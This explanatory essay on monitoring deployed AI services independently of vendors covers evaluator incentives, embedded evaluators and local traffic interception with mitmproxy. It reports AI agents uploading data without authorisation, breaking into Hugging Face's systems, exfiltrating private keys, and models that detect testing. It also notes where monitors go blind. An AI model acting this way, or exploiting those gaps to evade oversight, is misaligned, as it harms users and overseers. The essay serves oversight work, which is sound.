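# AI safety monitoring that does not depend on the vendor's cooperation

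## What an independent safety monitor is and what it needs

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to AI models that run on the companies' own computers. Customers send requests over the internet, through a web page or a program on their own computer, and see the answer but very little of what produced it. An AI safety monitor is software or an organisation that repeatedly checks such a service while people are using it and reports unsafe or undisclosed behaviour, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice or a coding tool uploading a file nobody asked it to send. A monitor is independent of the vendor, the company that builds or runs the service, to the extent that it can work without anything the vendor could withhold.

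Monitoring differs from the tests that vendors and outside specialists now commonly run before a model's release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, explains why those tests cannot settle how a model will behave after release. They mostly take place in controlled environments, and the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use. The report defines monitoring as any measurement, potentially continuous, of a system that is already at least partly in operation. This is broader than safety monitoring, since it includes matters such as whether the servers stay up, but it usefully separates monitoring from pre-release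 testing. Putting a hundred questions to a model once, in the month before launch, is an evaluation, while putting the same questions to the live service every Monday is monitoring. The repetition matters because vendors keep changing their products. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), who argue for outside audits of the leading AI companies in *Frontier AI Auditing*, think that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

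Vendors also run safety filters on live traffic, often using a guard model, which is trained to classify text or actions as safe or unsafe. These filters work repeatedly and after release, but they watch the customer and report to the vendor, whereas an independent monitor watches the service and reports to the user or the public. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) describes how a provider might look for misuse by its customers. For instance, a very high rate of face-recognition requests might point to mass surveillance, and the provider would receive the alert. Under Anthropic's *Zero data retention* terms, the company may keep the inputs and outputs of a session flagged for a policy violation for up to two years, even if the customer has arranged for it to store nothing.

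### The path of a request

Suppose someone asks a chatbot in a browser whether two medicines are safe to take together. The question first exists as text in the web page. The vendor wrote that page, but it runs on the user's computer, so a browser add-on the user chooses can record the question and, later, the answer. The user controls this capture point (the place where a monitor records evidence), although the vendor can redesign the page at any time.

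The browser then encrypts the text with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the standard protection for traffic between a program and a remote server. The two ends agree on secret keys, so anyone in between, such as an office network or an internet provider, cannot read the text, though they can usually see which server the traffic goes to, when, and how much of it there is. An independent monitor therefore has to record the content on the user's machine, before encryption or after decryption. TLS protects the text only in transit. Defra, Britain's environment department, notes in *Claude Code*, its guide to one of Anthropic's products, that Anthropic can still read users' prompts and the replies.

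Once the vendor's server has decrypted the user's question, the vendor controls every point where data can be captured. The server may add to the question before the model receives it. For example, OpenAI says its Responses API, the interface through which developers call its models, combines the user's prompt with the earlier conversation and with instructions about tools. Filters may also check the question and the answer. Javadi and colleagues list what a provider could record at this stage: the time and the customer's network address, the whole request, the whole response, the by-products of processing it, and any usage profile the provider derives later. They had services such as face recognition in mind, but the list also applies to chatbots. They note that billing by the request already requires some of this record-keeping. The user therefore has good evidence of what they sent and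 received, but only the vendor's word for which model answered, what instructions it had and whether a filter changed the result.

A coding agent repeatedly sends requests over the same route, and it leaves traces elsewhere too. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as by running commands or editing files. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design as a language model for reasoning, a set of tools, and a control loop that carries messages between them. Claude Code, the subject of the Defra guide, is one such agent. According to Anthropic, it runs on the user's machine and sends prompts and model outputs over the network using TLS.

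If a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing test, the model's first reply may be a tool call, such as an instruction to run the test. The program on the user's laptop runs the test and sends the output back, and the model chooses the next step. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this cycle continuing until the model stops issuing tool calls and writes a message to the user. That message may be a single line, while the main product is often the code the agent has changed on the user's disk. The requests sent to the vendor can contain much more than the final message suggests. Anthropic's *How Claude Science works with your data* explains that each request from that application includes, among other things, the conversation so far, the contents of files the model has read and the output of commands.

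The local actions all pass through the operating system. To open a file, start another program or connect to a server, a program must make a system call, which is a request that the core of the operating system (the kernel) carries out. Monitoring software can record these calls, and the computer's administrator (the user or an employer) decides whether to install it.

The agent program may also keep its own log. An older version of Anthropic's *Data policies* allowed Claude Code to store sessions on the user's machine for up to 30 days, a period the user could change. Such a file is on the user's disk, but the vendor's software determines what goes into it. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent runs a helper script that reads the user's private keys and uploads them. The agent's log contains one command, with no trace of the files or the destination,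 while a record of the system calls and network traffic contains both. The paper also points out that some vendors return the model's reasoning in encrypted form, so part of the reply can be unreadable even at the user's end.

All of this assumes that the agent runs its commands on the user's computer. OpenAI's Responses API can instead run them in a container, an isolated environment hosted by OpenAI, and stream the output back. The system calls then happen on a machine that the vendor controls, and the customer sees only what the vendor returns.

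### Four things a vendor can withhold

A monitor may need access, information, money or permission from the vendor.

The shallowest form of access is an ordinary account, which lets anyone use the service and look at its answers until the vendor closes the account. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to also have access to model internals, training processes and governance records, and to interview staff. Some of the pressure to open up comes from the EU's code of practice, which, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), requires companies whose models could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access for testing. Makers of open-weight models publish the parameters, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with adequate hardware can download and run the model. The vendor cannot take back copies that others have already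 downloaded.

An independent monitor needs information such as logs, incident records and the identity of the model version. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that the operator of a system often controls the most informative data about it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which concerns ways for outsiders to detect a loss of control over AI systems, similarly argues that independent monitors have the mandate to analyse incidents but lack the data. Even a company willing to share its data may face legal limits. Rao and colleagues cite work noting that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent.

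A safety monitor is financially dependent on a vendor that pays for its work and can decline to pay again. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other payment models. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies all pay into a common fund, since philanthropic support has proved unpredictable and insufficient. A pooled fund would make it harder for one company to punish its assessor, but the remedy looks partial because the money would still come from the industry being assessed.

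Permission covers both testing and publishing. Brundage and colleagues write that when developers give outsiders access to non-public material, they typically do so through bespoke contracts and can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its member firms use third-party assessments "where appropriate", which in practice lets the firms decide when to use them. Someone who finds a fault by chance faces a milder version of the same problem. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by vendors, security bodies and incident databases. Nine allowed public disclosure, and three let the reporter stay anonymous.

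We can roughly gauge how much a monitor depends on the vendor by asking, for each of these needs, what the monitor would lose if the vendor stopped cooperating.

| Monitor | Access | Information | Money | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own filter | Vendor's servers | All from the vendor | Vendor's budget | Vendor decides |
| Paid outside auditor | Internal access by contract | Documents, staff, logs | Vendor's fee | Contract terms |
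| Customer's tool reading the vendor's logs | Customer account with logs | The logs themselves | None | Terms of service |
| Local tool, analysis in a vendor's cloud | User account, plus the analysis service | Verdicts from the cloud | None | Terms of both services |
| Fully local tool | Ordinary user account | None | None | Terms of service |

A tool that reads the vendor's logs is less independent than it seems, even though the customer chose it and paid for it. If the vendor stops recording some kind of event, the tool can no longer detect that event, and the remaining logs may not show that anything is missing.

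A monitor that records an agent's activity locally may still rely on a vendor's model to judge it. AgentSight captures an agent's traffic and system calls on the machine where the agent runs, then passes the combined record to a second language model instructed to act as a security analyst. If that second model runs on a vendor's servers, the vendor can cut it off or alter it. AEGIS, a small open-source monitor, keeps its data on the user's machine but has an optional threat assessment that goes through Anthropic, according to its makers' account in Ecosyste.ms' *AEGIS* (2026). A user who turned that option on to watch Claude Code would be relying on Anthropic to assess its own product.

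A fully local tool avoids this by applying fixed rules, or an open-weight guard model, on the user's own hardware, but it still has to trust some parts of the system. *Agent-Warden* (2026), a monitor that tracks which programs touch which files, assumes that the Linux kernel and the hardware are sound at the start and that only the agent software is suspect. An agent that gained control of the kernel would fall outside that assumption. Any monitor of a remote service also needs the service to keep responding.

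### Independence and accuracy

An independent monitor can still be wrong. AgentSpy runs an agent in an isolated environment and applies fixed rules to its system calls, so it doesn't depend on the agent's help or on the agent's account of itself. Its generic rules detected four of the five categories of attack that Bühler and colleagues tried, but missed the fifth. The same rules raised no false alarms in 50 runs, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the runs were independent, a monitor that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless runs would still raise no false alarms in 50 of them about one time in thirteen.

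Another system-call monitor, *Tether* (2026), caught every violation on two sets of coding tasks and wrongly flagged between 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. Those figures cover only the runs whose actions it could model. At the 5.0% rate, 1,000 harmless runs and 10 harmful ones would produce 50 false alarms and 10 correct ones. A busy user may well stop reading alarms if five in every six are wrong.

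A vendor's own monitoring can be accurate, and it can find problems that no outsider would have found. In September 2026 OpenAI began to disclose cases in which its own agents had misbehaved. Bühler and colleagues describe one in which an agent that already had the correct data uploaded it to a public website without authorisation, just to get a link it could cite. Cooperation with outsiders has also produced results. Brundage and colleagues credit pre-release testing by the British and American government institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. They consider information gathered only from outside to be often misleading, which is surely true for risks inside a company.

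Readers of a vendor's report cannot tell whether it is complete, and the vendor has commercial reasons to leave things out. With a local monitor, the user has the record behind each alarm and can give it to someone else to check whether the alarm was correct.

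## Why a monitor that relies on the vendor shares its incentives

Suppose a vendor pays an outside firm to test its chatbot, and the firm finds that the chatbot sometimes recommends dangerous doses of a common medicine. The firm can publish this finding or leave it out of its report. A simple model shows how the vendor's power over the firm affects that choice, even if the vendor never asks for anything.

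Let V be the value of the future contracts and access the firm hopes to get from the vendor, and r the chance that it keeps them after a critical report. Reporting the fault then has an expected cost of (1 − r)V. Staying silent has an expected cost of qP, where q is the chance that somebody else finds the fault and shows that the firm missed or buried it, and P is the resulting penalty, such as fines or the loss of customers' trust. A firm that cared only about money would report the fault when (1 − r)V is smaller than qP.

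With V at $2 million, r at 0.6, q at 0.1 and P at $5 million, the expected cost of reporting is 0.4 × $2 million, or $0.8 million, and the expected cost of silence is 0.1 × $5 million, or $0.5 million. Silence therefore costs the firm $0.3 million less. With the other values unchanged, reporting would be cheaper if the chance of exposure exceeded 16%, or if the chance of keeping the vendor's business exceeded 75%.

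These numbers are only an illustration, and people at evaluation firms care about more than money. Many would report a dangerous fault whatever the consequences for them. The pressure probably has more effect on smaller decisions that an evaluator can settle in the vendor's favour without lying, such as which tests to run first, how strongly to word a finding, or whether to count a borderline result as a failure.

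If the vendor controls neither the monitor's pay nor its access, V is zero and reporting costs the monitor nothing, while silence still costs it $0.5 million. If the monitor takes no money from the vendor but needs access that is worth $1 million to it, reporting costs $0.4 million, slightly less than silence. However, that result depends on other people being able to catch a monitor that keeps quiet. If the monitor works inside the company on documents nobody else can see, q might be only 0.02, and silence would cost $0.1 million.

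| What the vendor controls | V | q | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and access | $2m | 0.1 | $0.8m | $0.5m |
| Access only | $1m | 0.1 | $0.4m | $0.5m |
| Access only, and nobody else can check | $1m | 0.02 | $0.4m | $0.1m |
| Neither | $0 | 0.1 | $0 | $0.5m |

A monitor that is independent of the vendor avoids the vendor's bias but can have the opposite one, toward raising too many alarms. For example, a company might sell monitoring software to 10,000 customers at $50 a year. If frequent alarms persuade 80% of them to renew instead of 70%, the alarms bring in an extra $50,000 a year whether or not they are correct. A nonprofit whose donors worry about AI may face a similar temptation. Checking a sample of the monitor's findings helps counter both biases, since it can expose a false alarm as easily as a missed fault.

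### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether such incentives change what auditors report comes from a two-year field experiment at factories in Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's emissions, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The court that designed the scheme foresaw conflicts of interest, so audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false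 reports could lose its certificate. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At that price, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers randomly placed about half of the experiment's 473 plants in a new system and left the rest to hire auditors as before. In the new system, each plant was randomly assigned an auditor, whom a central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, typically within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most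 accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Random assignment and central payment stopped the plant from rewarding a lenient auditor with more work, so the plant no longer controlled V in the model. The back-checks raised q, the chance of exposure, and the bonus gave auditors a direct reason to be accurate.

Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported only 7% of plants over the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% were over it in the back-checks. Auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, with 73% falling between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

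The new system cut these false reports by about 80% but did not end them. At the treated plants, auditors still reported 39% of particle readings just under the limit, while the back-checks found 14% there. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more violations at the plants that had not chosen them than at the plants that had. This rules out the explanation that the new system attracted more honest or more skilled auditors.

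Treated plants also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below untreated plants in a survey about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants seem to have made most of the cuts, which fits the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. The share of readings within the legal limits therefore barely changed. The average effect is less certain than the effect on reporting, because a few untreated plants with very high readings account for part of it. Capping the most extreme readings shrank it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

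None of the four changes had its own randomised test. The researchers introduced them as a package, partly because the sample was too small to test each one. The bonus began a year after the rest, and reported pollution at treated plants then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations. That suggests the bonus helped, though something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that the back-checks helped, since auditors whose work had recently been back-checked became more accurate at plants under the old system. Random assignment and central payment have no separate estimates.

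Duflo and colleagues expected the parts of the audit reform to depend on one another. If a central fund paid auditors but plants could still choose them, plants would look for lenient ones. If the state assigned auditors at random but set the fee too low, auditors could not afford to take the readings. The experiment therefore gives limited support to proposals that change only who pays AI evaluators.

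AI companies also differ from textile plants in two important ways. A plant in Gujarat had to submit an audit or risk closure, whereas AI companies have mostly given evaluators access voluntarily. And a laboratory can measure how much of a pollutant is in a water sample, but experts often disagree about whether an AI system's behaviour is dangerous.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid the agencies to rate them. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl blames this arrangement for ratings that did not match the real risks. If one agency refused to give a bundle the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. The government had certified the agencies, but this did not make their ratings accurate.

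Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that are more informative than bad ratings alone, since the agencies could have misjudged the housing market along with almost everyone else. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at one agency. The team that monitored existing securities judged them more accurately than the team closer to selling ratings, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake. Both studies found the pattern the model predicts, though neither was an experiment.

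Scholl adds that the penalties for poor ratings were a decade or so away and never large enough to threaten an agency's survival, while an agency that turned business down lost it at once. To a firm that discounts the future at 10% a year, a $5 million penalty ten years from now is worth about $1.9 million today, so the expected cost of silence in the example falls from $0.5 million to $0.19 million.

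### Who pays for embedded evaluators

The most direct test of this argument in AI came in September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for independent observers to work inside AI companies and evaluate their most powerful models. These observers, now called embedded evaluators, are supposed to have access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised something similar.

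Six days later Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

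Accenture is also Anthropic's business partner. The two companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In the model, V should include that business as well as the evaluation fee. If the business raised V to $20 million and nothing else changed, a critical report would cost Accenture $8 million and silence would still cost $0.5 million.

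This may overstate the danger. Anthropic has commercial reasons to keep a useful partner even after an unwelcome report, and it would look bad if it publicly invited scrutiny and then dropped the first firm to provide any. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other AI developers. Accenture would then depend less on any one developer, but it would still depend on the industry because it makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI.

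On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make an embedded evaluator independent. The signatories, who later numbered more than 200, wrote that leading AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that evaluators should not accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture's joint business group seems hard to reconcile with the condition about other business.

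A vendor can satisfy the condition on payment by paying a flat fee for a report, whatever it contains, and still decide after reading it whether to commission another. Plants in Gujarat had this power until the experiment took it away. Anthropic's own requirements for evaluators, set out in October, are stricter. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, they rule out financial dependence on the company altogether. It is unclear how an evaluator that Anthropic funds directly could meet them.

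### Access without pay

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI models, needs access from vendors even though they do not pay it. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units vendors use to measure model use. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That answers the charge about money, but personal ties can also make people reluctant to criticise one another, and the model does not account for those ties.

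In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, investigated a serious incident at OpenAI. Agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the investigators' report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* reports that the investigators also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that, apart from the redactions, they removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the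 report.

This evidence is unusually direct because it comes from the evaluators themselves, who had no fee to protect. They were concerned not only about their own next invitation but also that a harsh report might lead other companies to keep outsiders away from future incidents, so even an evaluator with no interest in its own prospects could have had a reason for restraint. We cannot tell from their statement how much these concerns affected the report, and the effect may have been very small.

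Other evaluators seem to feel the same pressure. California State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Her account is second-hand and doesn't show whether the evaluators left anything out.

### Who controls the report

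An evaluator that has its own funding and works inside the company may still need permission to publish. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had endorsed their editorial independence. But in October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as recently as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

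Both companies at least partly disputed this account. Anthropic said that it did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

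Companies have a legitimate concern that evaluators might pass trade secrets to a rival, whether through a published report or from memory. But the details a company most wants to protect, such as how it trained a model, can also show how dangerous the model is. A company with the right to remove trade secrets can therefore remove evidence about safety, even if it acts in good faith.

By 15 October Anthropic had settled on three levels of access for outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR has the highest level, with similar publication rights and close to employee-level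 access. Six of its staff have company hardware, office space and use of internal systems, but cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review. A trial period is understandable when two organisations have little experience of each other, but it means SecureBio is writing about a company that will then decide whether to expand its access and publication rights. V and r apply here too, with access in place of money.

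METR's first results under the new arrangement count against the simplest version of the model, in which an evaluator thinks only of keeping its access. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined what Anthropic had written about AI systems that do AI research. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator concerned only with access would have had good reason to leave out the second conclusion.

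We can't tell from one published disagreement how many others an evaluator softened, and this one left Anthropic's main conclusion standing. Still, it suggests that a contractual right to publish can give evaluators some of the independence that central payment gave auditors in Gujarat. Anthropic could still decline to renew the arrangement, but it would be doing so after publicly promising not to veto such findings.

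METR's longer report from the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is less encouraging. It is about how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR used its right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings relied on that material.

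Readers therefore know that important evidence exists, but they cannot check whether it supports the conclusions. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would have been useful. This resembles the third row of the table above. An evaluator's mistake, honest or deliberate, is hard to catch if almost no one else can see the evidence.

### When the vendor keeps the log

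Customers who pay for their own monitoring can face the same incentives if they rely on the vendor's records. In August 2025 Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, described a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. When Copilot summarised a file for an employee, the customer's audit log was supposed to record the access. Korman found that this record could be missing if he asked Copilot not to link to the file.

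According to Korman, Microsoft fixed the fault but told him it did not plan to notify customers because they would get the fix automatically. That reasoning makes sense for a fault whose effects end with the repair, but this one may have left customers with incomplete logs from before the fix, and a company investigating a leak from that period would have wanted to know.

A customer's own monitoring tool would also have missed the file access if it relied on those logs. Announcing the fault would have somewhat embarrassed Microsoft, and customers were unlikely to find it in the logs. File access records made on a customer-controlled machine could have exposed the gap, but only if the file was on that machine, and many Copilot customers keep their files on Microsoft's servers.

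### The case for cooperation

The strongest reason to work with vendors is the evidence they hold. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a thorough investigation of an incident would require investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. A monitor on a user's laptop can do none of this. For questions about what happens inside a company, an evaluator with somewhat compromised incentives may still be much more useful than an independent one with no access.

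The Hugging Face investigation supports this view, although OpenAI's cooperation also produced evidence that no outsider could have collected. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the work took six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI had at first supplied an incomplete record, for whatever reason, and less persistent investigators might have based their report on it.

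Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners. Regulators place examiners inside large banks because these banks know their own risks better than any outside observer does. Clubic notes that Anthropic itself calls the parallel imperfect. Its main weakness is that bank examiners answer to a public authority, and a bank cannot replace them with friendlier ones.

Reputation can also keep an evaluator honest, because a firm that wants to keep working for years needs people to believe its evaluations. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, lost its customers after Enron collapsed. Scholl mentions that case but doubts that it is typical. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000, and governments have been reluctant to let another large accounting firm fail because so few remain. Reputation works best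 when outsiders eventually learn whether the auditor was right, as they do when an audited company collapses. They may never learn whether a redacted report on an AI model was right.

Legal liability gives vendors a reason to want accurate findings. A company that may have to pay for the harm its product causes would rather learn about a fault before release than in court. This is a good reason to commission honest private tests but a weaker reason to publish the results, since a record that the company knew about a fault may help the people suing it. Much of the disagreement about cooperation seems to come from treating honest testing and honest publication as the same thing, when an evaluator can be frank with the vendor in private and still be cautious in public.

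Governments could also license evaluators and set standards for their work. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws of this kind. One sets standards for independent verification organisations, which would employ evaluators, and the other creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend in November whether the state should require developers of the most powerful systems to have embedded evaluators, and whether it should define what counts as an adequate audit.

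Licensing evaluators would not by itself stop a vendor from choosing the most lenient one, though standards could exclude incompetent evaluators and the threat of losing a licence would raise the penalty for a dishonest report. Gujarat already had certified auditors who could lose their certificates, and more than a quarter of their readings falsely showed compliance. Scholl makes the same objection to a proposal from Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, that would give developers partial protection from liability if they opted in to certification by licensed verifiers. He expects the verifiers to compete on speed and cost while applying the minimum rules the government allows.

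Matt O'Shaughnessy, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment just to satisfy the law. Assessors may then find it harder to persuade a company to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan is more worried about voluntary testing, which companies can stage to reassure the public, and she thinks strong legal requirements would prevent that. Both could be right, since a mandate can guarantee a test even if nobody at the company wants to learn from it.

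Some proposals would make poor evaluations more likely to be exposed without replacing the evaluators. Caroline Siegel-Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work. She also wants a pooled fund to pay for evaluations. The signatories of the September letter suggested that each company admit several evaluation groups and give them the same access as its own safety staff. A second group inside the company could serve the same role as Gujarat's engineering colleges if it examined the same evidence and the company could not punish it for disagreeing.

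Random assignment is harder to apply to AI than it was in Gujarat. Scholl points out that it would weaken the competition meant to make verifiers develop better tests, because a firm would gain no customers by improving its methods. That loss may matter a lot in AI, where evaluators are still working out what to measure, though it matters little for boiler smoke, where the method is well established. A bonus for accuracy could replace some of the lost incentive, but only for tests that someone else can repeat and score.

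## Recording what an AI tool sends over the network

Users can check what an AI tool sends by recording its traffic on their own machines, without relying on the vendor's settings page or logs. In July 2026 a researcher used this method to show that a coding agent from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was uploading its users' entire projects. The method costs very little, but the results are easy to misread, and the researcher withdrew one important conclusion.

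### Reading encrypted traffic with a local proxy

A local proxy is a program on the user's machine that passes traffic between other programs and the internet. An ordinary proxy cannot read the encrypted traffic it forwards. mitmproxy, a free tool, can read it because it replaces the single encrypted connection with two, one between the AI tool and mitmproxy and another between mitmproxy and the vendor's server.

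Certificates exist to prevent this kind of interception. A certificate is a signed file that ties an encryption key to a server's name. Before a program sends anything private, it checks that the certificate names the right server and that an authority on the computer's trusted list has signed it. mitmproxy therefore creates its own certificate authority the first time it runs, and the user chooses to add that authority to the list. According to mitmproxy's *About Certificates*, every installation generates a different authority, so one user cannot intercept another's traffic.

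When a coding agent then sends a prompt to its vendor, the exchange goes like this:

1. The agent requests a connection to the vendor's server. The proxy replies that the connection is open, although so far the agent has reached only the proxy.
2. The agent starts to set up TLS and gives the name of the server it wants.
3. The proxy puts the agent on hold, connects to the real server and reads its certificate.
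4. The proxy creates a substitute certificate with the same names, signs it with its own authority and presents it to the agent.
5. The agent accepts the substitute because the user has approved that authority. It encrypts the prompt with keys it shares with the proxy.
6. The proxy decrypts the prompt, saves a copy, encrypts it again for the real server and sends it on.
7. The server's answer comes back the same way, and the proxy saves that too.

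The proxy works without the vendor's agreement because the vendor's server receives an ordinary encrypted connection. Attackers use the same technique on other people's networks, but here the user owns the machine and started the program whose traffic the proxy inspects.

McCanna's *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying* shows how to confine the proxy to one program. McCanna starts Claude Code with three environment variables, settings that apply only to that program and whatever it launches. Two send its traffic through the proxy, and the third adds the proxy's certificate authority to those Claude Code accepts. This works because Claude Code runs on Node.js, which reads the third variable when it starts. Programs written in other languages, such as Go or Rust, may need the authority added to the computer's own list of trusted authorities. Other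 programs then accept it too, so it is sensible to remove it after the test.

Each entry in the record gives the destination, the size and content of the request, and the server's response, including a status code such as 200 for success. When McCanna asked Claude Code to fetch a web page, the record showed the request going directly from the user's machine to that website. Other requests sent the prompt and the results of tool use to Anthropic, and others sent usage statistics to Datadog, a monitoring company. The record also contained the secret key that Claude Code uses to identify the customer. Anyone who obtained the key could run up charges on the account, so whoever runs such a monitor has to protect its logs as carefully as a password.

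### Traffic the proxy cannot read

Some traffic never reaches the proxy. mitmproxy's *Getting Started* notes that programs take their proxy settings from different places, including the operating system and environment variables. Some programs ignore these settings altogether. For those, mitmproxy has a transparent mode, in which a firewall on the same machine redirects their connections to the proxy. The programs still have to accept the proxy's certificate.

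An AI tool may reject the recording proxy's certificate, because some programs accept only certificates their maker has chosen in advance, a practice called certificate pinning. The user can let those connections through without decrypting them and record only their destination and size. The user can also modify the program to remove the check, but this can expose a researcher to legal risk. A monitor inside the operating system can sometimes avoid the problem by reading the text before the program encrypts it. xAI's agent did not use pinning against the proxy in July 2026, but a vendor could add it in any update.

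Traffic may be hard to interpret even after the proxy has decrypted it, because a program can compress or encrypt a file before sending it over TLS. Searching the log for a sentence from the file would then find nothing, although the log contains the file.

### The tests of Grok Build

*What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (2026), by the pseudonymous researcher cereblab, describes tests of version 0.2.93 of Grok Build, a coding agent run from a text terminal. Cereblab ran the tests on a Mac with an ordinary consumer login and needed no help from xAI, but had to upgrade the free account to finish them after its usage limit cut one run short.

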